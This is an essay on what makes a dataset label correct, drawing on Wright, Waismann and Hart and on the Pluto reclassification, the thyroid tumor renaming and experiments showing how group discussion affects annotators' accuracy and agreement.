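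The philosopher Crispin Wright developed this contrast in the 1980s and 1990s, distinguishing judgments that track a fact from judgments that determine it. The formula with $S$ and $C$ can be true in both cases, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to either reading. The woman behind the van was on foot whether or not anybody would judge her to be, so good judges track that fact. It is more plausible that a joke is funny just because it amuses suitable people in a suitable mood.

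Wright proposed a test for telling the two apart. He first limited the formula to occasions when the conditions actually hold, because adding a judge can change the thing judged. A street with nobody in it would no longer be empty if an ideal observer stood there to look. The limited version is

$$\text{if } C \text{ holds, then } (x \text{ is a } K \iff S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is a } K)$$

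Judgments are candidates for determining the facts only if the statement that the two match under certain conditions meets four requirements. Anyone who understands the concept must be able to see that the statement is true without running an experiment. The conditions must have real content, and can't just amount to "whatever it takes to be right". Whether the conditions hold must not depend on which things are $K$. There must also be no better explanation of the match between judgment and fact, such as the judges' good eyesight.

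Color does fairly well on this test, since it is nearly a truism that a red thing looks red to normal viewers in daylight. Shape does worse, because the conditions for judging it already include a fact about shape. To judge whether a sheet of metal is square, a person has to look at it from several sides, and the sheet must keep its shape in the meantime.

This matters for relabeling because ideal judges can discover that an old label was wrong independently of their verdict only if they track a fact that doesn't depend on it. In the woman's case, the next frame of the video shows her walking, and the team could show it to a skeptic without mentioning the panel. If the ideal judge's verdict determines the correct label, an old label can still be wrong, since a hurried annotator may answer differently. But it is wrong only because the ideal judge would say so, and a skeptic who doubts that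 answer has no further evidence to check.

"Pedestrian" seems to involve both kinds of judgment. Judges track the fact that the man is riding a bicycle. The exclusion of bicycle riders from the city's concept seems more like something the engineers determined. For a panel in 2026, however, the engineers' decision is a fact about the past. Panel members can find or overlook the written exclusion, but their opinion of it makes no difference. So a panel can track a boundary that somebody else determined, provided it knows that this is its job.

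### When ideal judges would disagree

Several philosophers have doubted that idealization leads to a single verdict. David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel criticized theories on which a person's good is whatever they would want with full information. Sobel used the example of a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would need to know what each is like, but after a few you can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

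The same difficulty can arise when a project wants to label posts that would shock a first-time reader. An annotator who has read 50,000 such posts knows far more about them than a newcomer does, and for that reason can't react as a newcomer would.

A different problem is that an idealized labeler's answer might depend on the order in which they learned things. Two copies of one annotator could read the same material in different orders. The first starts with crash statistics and comes to think of pedestrians as people a car could injure. The second starts with the rules for sidewalks and comes to think of them as people who belong on the sidewalk. After each has read everything the other has, both have consistent views, but the first might still count cyclists as pedestrians and the second might not. Each would approve of their own education, but that approval is weak evidence, because people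 who come out of almost any process will judge it by the standards it gave them.

Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. One possible solution is the relativism of the title, which lets the answer vary with the people concerned. For labels, that would bring the idealized-labeler view close to strong perspectivism, with one right label for each group.

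If idealizing a labeler changes them enough, it is also doubtful that the resulting judgment is still theirs. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a pattern in a mathematical game will die out. With enough education, the hunter-gatherer might come to share this interest, but it is less clear that this would show what they had wanted all along.

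Defenders can reply that the formula doesn't need agreement on every case. An item is definitely a pedestrian if every reasonable way of idealizing the original labelers leads to yes, and definitely not one if every way leads to no. Where they split, the concept leaves the case open. On this version, the woman behind the van is a pedestrian and the reflection in the shop window isn't, while the scooter rider remains open, so a new label for him is a refinement. I think this is the best version of the view for sorting relabels, but it depends on starting from the original labelers. If today's panel were included too, the cyclist would also be an open case, even though the instructions exclude him.

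*Eliciting latent knowledge* contains another partial remedy, this one for manipulation. Suppose someone who wants more paperclips makes a clever ten-second advertisement, and watching it leads me, five years later, to devote my life to making them. I may never notice anything wrong with my reasoning. But in advance I would have been indifferent between watching that advertisement and many others, and nearly all the versions of me who watched a different one think the paperclip plan is bad. The paper suggests averaging over these versions so that one odd outcome carries little weight, but says the idea needs much more work.

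A labeling project could imitate this by training annotators on the same material in different orders and distrusting any verdict that only one order produces. This would expose accidents of training, but not a change that every annotator had undergone before the training began, because that change would have shifted the average too.

### Why these conditions and not others?

One view is that judgments determine the right label. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) challenges theories of this kind to explain why they discount the judgments people actually make. He compares idealizing judgments to replacing a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and a new battery would improve nothing.

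If there is a correct label for annotators to find, it obviously makes sense to ask for sharper images and calmer annotators. Someone who denies that there is a correct label needs another reason for wanting these improvements. One possible reason is that idealized judgments match our intuitions better, but Enoch finds this ad hoc. Another is that people do in practice seek out better-informed opinions, but Enoch answers that they do so because they believe there is a fact to find. He is more lenient toward theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept.

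Sobel argues that a theory which bases a person's good on desires has its own reason to prefer informed ones, a reason Enoch had not considered. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might clean the person's palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. The tester can do this without any idea which flavor the person will prefer. The precautions ensure that the person responds to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste. More generally, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing as it really is.

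Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where he maintained his objection. Dale Dorsey has argued that both sides overlooked the different roles idealization can play in such theories.

Sobel's reason supports some conditions on an idealized labeler but not others. An annotator who answers "no" to a gray smear is hardly making a judgment about the woman, so we have good grounds to ask what the annotator would say with a clear view. The same reasoning supports shuffling the images and hiding the detector's output. But it doesn't support conditions such as "thinks like a traffic engineer" or "cares about everyone a car could hit". Those conditions would decide the cyclist's case, in which both sides already see him clearly.

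### Conditions that guarantee the answer

Defining $C$ as "whatever conditions make $S$ right" makes the formula true for any concept. $S$ would then call the cyclist a pedestrian under $C$ if and only if he is one. The same holds for a judge guessing the number of atoms in the moon, and the definition doesn't help answer either question. Wright's second requirement excludes such definitions for this reason.

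The emptiness is harder to notice when it comes from words like "competent" or "unbiased". Suppose a project admits only annotators who pass a qualifying test, and the test's answer key counts cyclists as pedestrians. The project can then report that competent annotators agree about cyclists, but they agree because the project excluded those who didn't.

A better list has conditions that someone could check without knowing the right label. For example, the annotators must see the image at full resolution, spend at least five minutes on it, have the instructions in front of them, and not know what the detector answered. Such a list no longer guarantees the right label, because an annotator could meet every condition and still mistake a mannequin for a person. If the right label is a fact that annotators are trying to detect, this is no objection, because the list only describes people who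 are likely to be right, and a project can measure how often they are.

If the verdicts are supposed to determine the label, the list matters much more. One of its items is "have the instructions in front of them", and the city would have to say which edition. Careful judges exclude the cyclist if they have the old instructions, and include him if they have a new edition that admits him. So whoever chooses the edition decides the label before any ideal judge looks at the picture.

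Letting the ideal judges choose their own conditions doesn't help much, because we would first need to know which conditions to put them in when they choose. Yudkowsky's definition similarly requires the extrapolation to proceed as people would wish it to. The chain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* avoids this circularity by starting with an actual person, who picks the next one. This gives the chain a definite beginning, but it also carries over the first person's blind spots.

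### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Owain Evans and colleagues tried to approximate a modestly idealized judge. They started from the problem that careful judgments take a long time. If 1,000 images each need ten minutes of thought, judging them all takes about 167 hours. Collecting ten-second judgments for all 1,000 and careful ones for just 50 takes about 11 hours. A model that learned from those 50 how people's answers change with more thought might predict the careful answers for the other 950.

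The team collected quick and slower judgments on two tasks. One was Fermi estimation, where people work out a rough answer to a numerical question from things they already know, and the other was judging whether political statements are true. The team treated prediction somewhat like recommending films, where a system uses the ratings that a person and others have given to fill in the person's missing ratings. They tested several standard algorithms, but reported that their dataset had serious limitations and that others would need to build a better one. The project is therefore more useful as a design than as evidence that the method works.

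In the formula, $S$ was an ordinary person and $C$ was that person with more time. Both tasks have answers that don't depend on the participants, so researchers can check whether slower judgments are better. They can't check the cyclist label this way unless someone supplies the engineers' standard. Even if a model predicted perfectly that an annotator who says no after ten seconds will say yes after ten minutes, the city wouldn't know whether the annotator had corrected a mistake or changed their idea of a pedestrian.

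The 2021 delegation chain also relies on predicted judgments, over a much longer period, but the predictions can be less detailed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu expect an AI to keep people safe and preserve their options until they have worked out what they want, not to foresee in any detail what people in the distant future will think. A city with disputed labels could similarly keep the images and both labels until someone is in a better position to decide.

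## The view that a ruling makes the label correct

On the fifth view of correctness, an adjudicator's ruling makes a label correct, just as a baseball umpire's call puts the batter out whatever the players think. In terms of Wright's distinction, the ruling determines the right label rather than tracking one that already existed. It comes from an actual panel on a particular day, not from the idealized labeler.

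This view is most attractive in the case of the man on the electric scooter. The city's instructions have no rule about scooters, and if the engineers never thought about scooters, their intentions may not help either. Somebody still has to label the image, and once an authorized person does, annotators can follow that label.

### Why definitions run out

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have gaps of this kind, which he called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies.

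In Waismann's first example, an animal looks like a cat and purrs when stroked, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary powers or a member of a new species, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle which. His second example is a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Some philosophers reply that "gold" names whatever natural kind science discovers, so later research would settle the case, but few people would say this about "pedestrian".

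Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we know where the doubtful cases lie and can set a cutoff, such as 1.835 meters in an example from Shapiro and Roberts. A cutoff can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance what new kinds of cases will arise. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" needed no rule for choosing between the woman who produces the egg and the woman who carries the child until medicine allowed them to be different people.

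Shapiro and Roberts explain that when an unforeseen case arises, speakers can decide it one way or the other, let the word acquire two uses, or coin a new term. Driving datasets have done all three with scooter riders, and each project chose a label rather than discovering what scooter riders already were. Waymo counts them as pedestrians, the emergency-braking project doesn't, and *MicroVision* uses a new term, "e-scooterist".

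The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to rules in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly covers cars and buses, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators can't settle every such question in advance because they don't know which cases will arise and haven't decided what they want in those cases. Here, they decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars in, but they didn't consider whether it mattered more than children's play. Whoever rules on the toy car has to decide that, and in doing so makes the aim of the rule more definite.

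*H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart's point was mainly about policy and depended less on the nature of language than readers have assumed. Even if a legislature could fix the meaning of "vehicle" forever, it would be settling future questions without knowing what they would be. Similarly, the city's engineers had never had to choose whether the detector was meant to measure foot traffic or to protect people from cars, and whether a scooter rider should count depends on that choice.

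### Hart's scorer

Hart argued that a court's rulings on what a law means can be final without being infallible, so the law is not simply whatever the courts say it is. He compared courts to the official scorer in a game. The players at first keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, because a player's objection has no effect on the result. But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If a drunk or careless scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

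Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides, so the scorer can't make a mistake. Players who make statements about the score can only be predicting what the scorer will announce. In an ordinary game, a player who says "that wasn't a run" is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without the scorer's authority.

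The comparison with an umpire therefore isn't enough to support the fifth view. A batter is out for the purposes of the game once the umpire says so, but people who watch a replay can still sensibly say the decision was wrong. They couldn't if the umpire's making a decision were enough to make it correct.

*Final But Not Infallible* (1998) explains how a verdict can be final and still be wrong. A judge who says "X is guilty" changes X's legal status and also asserts something about what X did. Some theories of language don't distinguish these two acts, which oddly implies that a false verdict becomes true as soon as the judge pronounces it. The paper avoids this by separating two disputes. The verdict ends the dispute between the parties, but in a second dispute, between the judge and anyone who doubts the verdict, it is a claim that the judge must defend with reasons. Someone convicted of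 a crime they didn't commit is legally guilty until another court overturns the verdict, but the judge's claim about what they did is still false.

An adjudicated label has the same two parts. When a supervisor enters "yes" for the cyclist, that becomes the label on record, and the next detector will train on it. The supervisor is also claiming that the cyclist falls under the city's concept. The supervisor's authority puts the label on record, but it can't make the claim true. Projects need someone with this authority to end disputes so that training can start. Appeals have to stop somewhere, and the last person to hear one can also be wrong. Hart noted that settling disputes quickly and finally means some mistakes will stand.

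He also described how a scorer can end up changing the game. An occasional wrong ruling doesn't change cricket, but if the scorer regularly ignores the scoring rule and the players accept it, at some point they are no longer playing cricket. Similarly, if one panel approves a cyclist, it has made a mistake, even though its ruling is official. If every panel approves cyclists for ten years and the city accepts this, the city has acquired a different concept, although the change has no exact date. Even then, the labels that excluded cyclists under the old concept were right when annotators gave them.

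### The vote on Pluto

Astronomers had long managed without a precise definition of "planet" when, in the early 2000s, they found a series of icy bodies beyond Neptune. One of them, Eris, has around a third more mass than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too, and it was unclear where the list would end (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*).

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which names celestial bodies, worked on a definition of "planet" for nearly two years before its members met in Prague in August 2006 to vote on one. In a draft published during the meeting, the IAU (2006) proposed that a planet is a body that orbits a star, is neither a star nor a satellite, and has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape. Richard Binzel, a member of the drafting committee, said, "Nature decides whether or not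 an object is a planet." The proposed definition would have given the solar system 12 planets, including Pluto, its companion Charon, the asteroid Ceres and Eris.

Eight days later the members adopted a different definition. The IAU (2006) announced in *Result of the IAU Resolution Votes* that a planet must also have cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Pluto hasn't, so it became a "dwarf planet". Schilling, in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*, reported that the majority explicitly meant the new requirement to exclude Pluto, leaving eight planets.

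Nobody learned anything about Pluto in those eight days that could explain the difference. Whether Pluto is round and whether it has cleared its orbit did not depend on the vote, but the members decided which of these facts should matter. Some of their votes were close. A separate proposal to define "plutonian objects" failed by 183 votes to 186, so two members could have reversed the result by switching sides.

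Pluto's old label, "planet", was right by the standard in use at the time, and removing it reflected a change in that standard. Pluto had been a standard example of a planet since its discovery in 1930. It also satisfies the stock definition Waismann gave in 1950, "a heavenly body revolving round the sun", though astronomers can't have followed that definition literally, since it would include every asteroid and comet. Eris was a new case on which earlier usage gave no clear answer, so labeling it a dwarf planet was closer to a refinement.

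The IAU presented its definition of "planet" as a new one, prompted by recent discoveries, and didn't accuse astronomers of an error. Most of them had gone on calling Pluto a planet for almost 30 years after learning in the late 1970s that it was tiny. Both facts count against the argument that Pluto's relabel was a correction. On that argument, "planet" had always meant one of the few large bodies around the Sun, and astronomers in the 1930s included Pluto because they believed it was far more massive than it is.

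A changed standard can still be an improvement. Brown (2026), who discovered Eris, argues in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet* that reinstating Pluto would owe more to nostalgia than to science. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has told Congress that he wants Pluto back, and Pearson reports that a definition that readmitted it might add over 100 other planets, perhaps including the Moon. These arguments are about which definition to use, so more precise measurements of Pluto wouldn't settle them.

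The new definition also has open texture. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter. It orbits a brown dwarf, an object with a mass between that of a planet and a star, and the brown dwarf orbits a star. Astronomers don't know whether to call this world a moon or a planet. The 2006 definition doesn't settle the question because it covers only bodies that orbit the Sun.

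In Hart's terms, the IAU's members were rewriting the scoring rule when they voted, rather than acting as scorers. They had the standing to do so, at least for astronomers. The IAU also promised a procedure for sorting borderline objects into dwarf planets and other bodies. Whoever applies that procedure acts as a scorer and could misclassify an object, for instance by misjudging its shape.

### A tumor that is no longer called cancer

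The second decision depended much more on a discovery. Pathologists used to diagnose one type of thyroid tumor as the "encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma". They classed it as cancer because its cell nuclei look like those of papillary carcinoma, even when no cells had broken through the capsule around the tumor. Yuri Nikiforov and colleagues (2016) reviewed this practice with 24 thyroid pathologists from seven countries in *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma*.

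They followed up 109 patients whose tumors had not invaded the capsule or nearby blood vessels. After a median of 13 years, all were alive with no sign of disease, although 67 had had only one lobe of the thyroid removed and none had received radioactive iodine. Among 101 patients with invasive tumors, 12 had an adverse event such as a recurrence or distant spread. The group therefore dropped the word "carcinoma" from the noninvasive tumor's name and called it "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features" (NIFTP). They wanted to spare patients needless treatment and the fear of a cancer diagnosis, and estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 people a year.

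A pathologist who diagnosed such a tumor as carcinoma in 2010 had applied the criteria of the time correctly, and in that sense the old label was right. But doctors and patients also take "cancer" to mean a tumor that can invade and spread, and the follow-up suggests that these tumors very rarely do. By that meaning, the criteria were wrong and the renaming corrected them. The case for a correction is considerably stronger here than for Pluto, because the old name implied a prediction that turned out to be poor.

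None of the 109 patients had a recurrence, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Surgeons had also removed all of the tumors, so the study can't rule out that some would have become invasive if left in place. The group had to decide how much risk a tumor must carry to be called "cancer".

In 2018 the group tightened its 2016 criteria after reports that some tumors that met them had spread to lymph nodes. The reports counted against the criteria because the criteria were supposed to identify tumors that don't spread. If the group's ruling had made its labels correct, the reports could not have counted against them.

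Waismann would probably have doubted that there is always an answer to whether a word like "cancer" has changed its meaning. He discussed whether "time" gained a new meaning when people first found ways to measure it, and concluded that the expression "same meaning" is too blurred to settle the question. If he was right, some relabels will be neither clearly corrections nor clearly changes of standard, and the thyroid tumor may be one of them. The cyclist is not such a case, because the city's instructions explicitly exclude him.

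### Ground truth as a construction

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels that researchers treat as true when they train or score a model. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that people and technologies together construct these labels, and that researchers should report the choices involved. Someone chooses where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the categories and who assigns them. Each choice could have been different, which would have produced a different ground truth for the same task.

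They propose that such datasets still have "situated reliability", meaning that people can rely on them in a particular context but not everywhere. They want dataset creators to document their choices and say where the labels apply. They also recommend building several ground truths for the same problem to see how much a model's results depend on which one is used. In reply to the objection that this is a burden, they accept that it takes work but consider it necessary.

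One example from Högberg and colleagues fits the ruling view very well. A team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. When the team regrouped the same pixels into five broader types, a newly trained model was right 92% of the time. Högberg and colleagues point out that which set of labels is right depends on what the labels are used for. People choosing a landing site for a rover have to decide which distinctions they need.

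The view fits a popular mushroom dataset from 1981 less well. Its labels came from a field guide, and its creator put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class without recording which they were. Whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on its label, and some of these species may well be edible. Their labels may therefore be false, even though they are final in Hart's sense because later researchers can't tell which species were known to be poisonous and which were labeled that way as a precaution.

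The same is true of a catalog of craters on Mars, whose creators counted a crater as fresh only if they had an earlier image of the spot without it. Högberg and colleagues observe that the creators therefore probably labeled some genuinely fresh craters "not fresh". This observation depends on when the craters formed, which the catalog's definition does not determine.

They describe the making of a ground truth as interpretative and contingent, "and therefore subjective", but subjectivity doesn't follow. A city can choose to measure its streets in feet or meters, but once it has chosen meters, the length of a street isn't a matter of opinion. The choices they list show that a dataset could have had different categories, but not that every label is open to choice once a category is in place.

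### How a panel can be wrong

The strongest form of the fifth view holds that any authorized ruling makes its label correct. Suppose all five members of a panel overlook the woman behind the van and rule "no". A second panel sees her and rules "yes". On this view, each ruling was correct while it stood, so the second panel didn't correct a mistake. Its members would surely disagree, and they could point to the next frame of the video as evidence that the woman was there.

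A more defensible version limits the power of a ruling to cases that the existing standard leaves open:

$$\text{right label for } x=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if the standard includes } x\\ \text{no} & \text{if the standard excludes } x\\ \text{the authorized ruling} & \text{if the standard leaves } x \text{ open}\end{cases}$$

An open case has no right label until someone rules on it. On this version of the view, the woman's new label is again a correction, and the scooter rider's is a refinement, like the grades that the retina specialists settled with sharper definitions. A panel that approves the cyclist has made a mistake, even if nobody can appeal its decision.

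But if a case is open whenever the panel says it is, restricting the view to open cases has no effect. Members who wanted to include cyclists could declare the question open and then answer it, and the label would cover whatever they chose, as in the game of scorer's discretion. The defender therefore has to accept that a panel can be wrong about whether it has a choice. Sometimes this will be hard to judge, as with the wheelchair user, whom the wording excludes although the engineers may not have meant it to.

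A panel can also go wrong when the case really is open:

- It may misread the facts, for example by ruling that the man counts because he is pushing himself along with one foot, when his scooter has a motor.
- It may lack the authority. A defendant can object that a court has no jurisdiction, and the city can object that it hired the panel to apply the instructions, not to extend them.
- It may be inconsistent, admitting one scooter rider and rejecting another in the same situation.

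Or the ruling may be a poor choice. If the city wants to know how crowded its sidewalks are, counting people who ride scooters in the road will distort the figures. Hart thought a choice in an open case should rest on resemblances that the chooser can defend as relevant. A ruling that fails this test is a bad one, even though the case had no correct label before the ruling.

A ruling also closes an open question. Once an authorized panel has counted scooter riders as pedestrians, that decision is part of the city's standard. If another panel excludes them five years later, it reverses a rule, and its new labels reflect a changed standard. If the city kept no record of the first ruling, the second would look like a refinement of the standard.

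The city can change its standard deliberately. If it rewrites the instructions to include cyclists, "yes" becomes the right label for the cyclist from then on. The astronomers in Prague knew they were voting on a definition, but a panel that looks at a photograph and answers "Is this a pedestrian?" may change the definition without realizing it.

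## Whether discussion leads panels to the right label, and to the same one

Discussing a disputed image may bring a panel's members closer to the right label or only closer to one another, and their verdict alone doesn't show which happened. Researchers have tested how much discussion improves labels when there is an answer key, and how often a second panel reaches the same verdict as the first. Agreement between panels doesn't show that their label is right, because both can make the same mistake.

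### Crowdworkers with an answer key

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked online workers to label two kinds of text. In the relation task, workers had a written definition of each relation and decided whether a sentence states that a person lived or died in a certain place. In the sarcasm task, they decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, without a definition of sarcasm. Five earlier annotators had split three to two on every review.

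Workers first labeled ten texts alone. The software then put them into groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. The groups exchanged typed messages in two timed rounds, and each member then gave a final answer in private. Members could choose either label or a third option, "irresolvable". After some workers dropped out, 308 discussions remained, 206 of them with two members against one and 102 with one against one.

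To check whether the improvement came from discussion or just from taking a second look, the team had 24 other workers reconsider their labels without seeing the others' labels, and 26 reconsider after seeing how their group had divided, but without discussion. It then scored everyone on the 25 relation sentences that had official answers. Workers who had discussed the sentences had significantly higher F1 scores than those who only looked again (p < 0.001) and those who only saw the split (p < 0.05). Neither group without discussion did detectably better than workers had on their first attempt. This suggests that the improvement came from hearing or giving reasons.

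The scores left out every label that a worker had changed to "irresolvable", which may account for some of the gain. If a worker had six of ten labels right and changed two of the wrong ones to "irresolvable", their score would rise from 60% to 75% without any label being corrected.

Accuracy also remained low after these discussions. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, report that only 48.9% of the labels on the relation task were right, although the groups discussed only sentences on which they disagreed. In their own study, each worker instead answered a language model's questions about their reasons. Accuracy was then 64.8%, and 28% of the workers became more confident, whereas the group discussions left confidence unchanged. On the sarcasm task, the two methods gave similar results. The studies used different workers, so the comparison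 is rough, but it suggests that people may benefit from having to defend a label even without hearing another person's view.

The gain in accuracy comes entirely from the task with a written definition. One worker explained that the group had looked up the definition of "lived in", which made the answer clear. A panel that had the city's instructions could settle the cyclist's case in the same way. Without them, it would be closer to the workers on the sarcasm task, where the researchers had no answer key and couldn't measure whether discussion helped.

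### Which disagreements people settle

Schaekermann and colleagues also examined which groups reached agreement. After the discussion, workers chose from a list of possible reasons for the disagreement, such as a "fuzzy definition", meaning that people may have had different definitions in mind. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of agreement change with these answers and features of the group.

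| Difference between groups | Odds of agreement multiplied by |
|---|---|
| All members call the case subjective, rather than none | 0.12 |
| All members cite contradictory evidence, rather than none | 0.23 |
| All members cite a fuzzy definition, rather than none | 0.23 |
| Members write equal amounts, rather than one writing almost everything | 0.23 |
| Two members against one, rather than one against one | 0.51 |

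For example, a group with a 75% chance of agreeing when nobody blames the definition (odds of three to one) would have about a 41% chance if everyone blamed it (odds of about 0.7 to one). Part of this association may exist because workers who had failed to persuade each other then blamed the definition, since they chose their reasons after talking.

If a panel remains split over the scooter rider after a real exchange of reasons, that is therefore some evidence that the concept leaves his case open. But agreement is much weaker evidence that the concept settles it. Disagreements about sarcasm were, if anything, slightly more likely to end in agreement than those about relations, even though the sarcasm task had no definition to appeal to. One member may have adopted another's idea of sarcasm. Workers also had a financial reason to agree, since the study offered a bonus whenever the whole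 group gave the expert answer.

The result for equal participation surprised the researchers, because people usually think balanced discussions are better. On the relation task, groups whose members wrote similar amounts were also less likely to agree on the right answer, though the estimate is very imprecise. This may be because some cases depend on a detail that only one member has noticed. That member explains it, the others accept the explanation, and the group reaches the correct label after a lopsided conversation. If so, making everyone talk equally wouldn't cause a panel to do worse, but a long, balanced discussion might mean that both sides have good arguments.

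### How exchange enlarges a majority

Discussion can also make a panel more united without making it more accurate. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, show that when people exchange yes-or-no answers, the initial majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. People rarely change their answer when most others agree with them but sometimes do when most disagree, so most switching is toward the majority.

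Let $m$ be the majority's share of the group, and let $f_{\text{maj}}$ and $f_{\text{min}}$ be the chances that a member of the majority or the minority switches. After one exchange, the expected share is

$$m' = m(1-f_{\text{maj}})+(1-m)f_{\text{min}}$$

Suppose 11 of 20 annotators call the cyclist a pedestrian. If people in the majority switch 5% of the time and people in the minority switch 30% of the time, the majority's expected share rises from 55% to about 66%, or 13 of the 20. Further exchanges at the same rates would take it toward 86%. This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so if 11 of the 20 had started out saying the cyclist was not a pedestrian, the same process would have enlarged that majority.

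Becker and colleagues tested this with 60 groups of about 20 people. Each group answered a factual question with two options, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Participants answered alone, saw how the others had answered, and then answered again. They earned more for correct answers.

The 33 groups that began with a correct majority gained an average of 9.3 percentage points in accuracy, while the 26 that began with a wrong majority lost an average of 6.3. One group began evenly split. Among the groups whose vote changed at all, every group that began with a correct majority improved, and 81% of those that began with a wrong majority got worse. In one group, the share choosing the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%, which fits a change from 10 to 14 people out of 19. If one of those 10 had first answered correctly, the group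 would have started with a correct majority.

People who started with the wrong answer changed it more often than people who started with the right one, 21% against 13%. This difference does not necessarily pull a group toward the right answer when most of its members start out wrong, because the people who are right then see most of the others disagreeing with them.

A wrong majority can grow even when people share numerical estimates instead of votes. In an older experiment that Becker and colleagues reanalyzed, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Based on their first estimates, 74% would have said the meal had fewer than 600 calories. After they saw one another's estimates, 84% would have said so, even though the average estimate had improved from 435 to 466. Presumably some people who had guessed above 600 moved down toward the average and ended up below 600, while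 low guessers moved up without reaching it. In the researchers' model, the majority shrinks only if the dividing line falls between the group's initial median estimate and its final average. Many yes-or-no labels also depend on which side of a line a measurement falls, including the macular edema label, which depends on how far a deposit lies from the center of vision.

### When a lone dissenter can win

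The same model shows when a minority can prevail. Let $w_{\text{maj}}$ and $w_{\text{min}}$ be the average influence of a member of each side. The process favors the initial majority as long as

$$\frac{m}{1-m}>\frac{w_{\text{min}}}{w_{\text{maj}}}$$

On a panel of three, a lone dissenter needs more than twice the influence of each colleague to prevail. A retina specialist who can point to a hemorrhage may well have that much influence, which would explain why the panel studied by Krause and colleagues often seems to have sided with an outvoted member. A panelist who remembers that the city excludes cyclists has less influence without a copy of the instructions to show the others.

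Majorities were less dominant in the discussions that Schaekermann and colleagues studied. When a group began split two against one, all three members ended up accepting the majority's label about half the time. The researchers take this as evidence that their procedure discourages people from just following the group. The other outcomes include discussions that never reached agreement, so this result doesn't show how often groups settled on the dissenter's label.

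Differences in procedure could explain the contrast. Participants in the experiment by Becker and colleagues saw only votes, while the crowdworkers exchanged reasons, could declare a case irresolvable, and gave their final answers without seeing the others'. Crowdworkers who saw how their group had divided but couldn't talk didn't become detectably more accurate, which is what we would expect from the crowd classification problem.

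Exchanging reasons may not always be enough, though. In one of the three older datasets in the reanalysis, groups could chat freely, and the model still correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in 76% of the cases tested. However, the votes were hypothetical, since the researchers derived them from people's estimates.

Becker and colleagues recommend that groups vote independently when they have to vote. If discussion is unavoidable, members can share facts without saying which answer they favor. In a labeling project, voting independently means recording each panelist's answer before the panel talks.

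Even when a panel reaches unanimity through discussion, another panel might easily have chosen the opposite label. Suppose 60% of the people the city might recruit would call the scooter rider a pedestrian. A randomly chosen panel of five then has a 68% chance of starting with a majority for "yes". If discussion always persuades the minority to join the initial majority, two such panels will reach opposite unanimous labels about 43% of the time.

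Panelists may not notice this risk. Before their discussions, the crowdworkers on the sarcasm task did no better than chance at predicting whether other people would disagree about a review. Convening another panel is the direct way to find out whether a verdict depends on who was on the first one.

### Five panels grading the same eyes

Specialist panels can produce very similar labels. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 photographs. One panel settled its disagreements in person. The other four worked remotely, with members taking turns to review each disputed image until they agreed. Two of the remote panels also used a rubric based on specific image features.

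Agreement with the in-person panel was 0.948 and 0.943 for the remote panels without the rubric, and 0.921 and 0.963 for those with it. The rubric reduced the number of rounds panels needed to settle a case but didn't consistently bring their grades closer to the in-person panel's.

These figures are quadratically weighted kappas, which penalize a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. On a five-point scale, a one-grade difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-grade difference, so the kappa can be high even when many labels differ slightly. For example, if a set contained equal numbers of each grade, and a second panel moved 20% of the images by one grade, with equal numbers going up and down between each pair of adjacent grades, the weighted kappa would be 0.95. Ordinary kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, would be 0.75.

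If one panel like these calls an eye healthy, another is unlikely to call it severely diseased. The figures are weaker evidence that panels would agree on changing a label from moderate to severe, which may be the kind of case that needs adjudication. They also cover all 499 photographs, including those on which the specialists agreed from the start.

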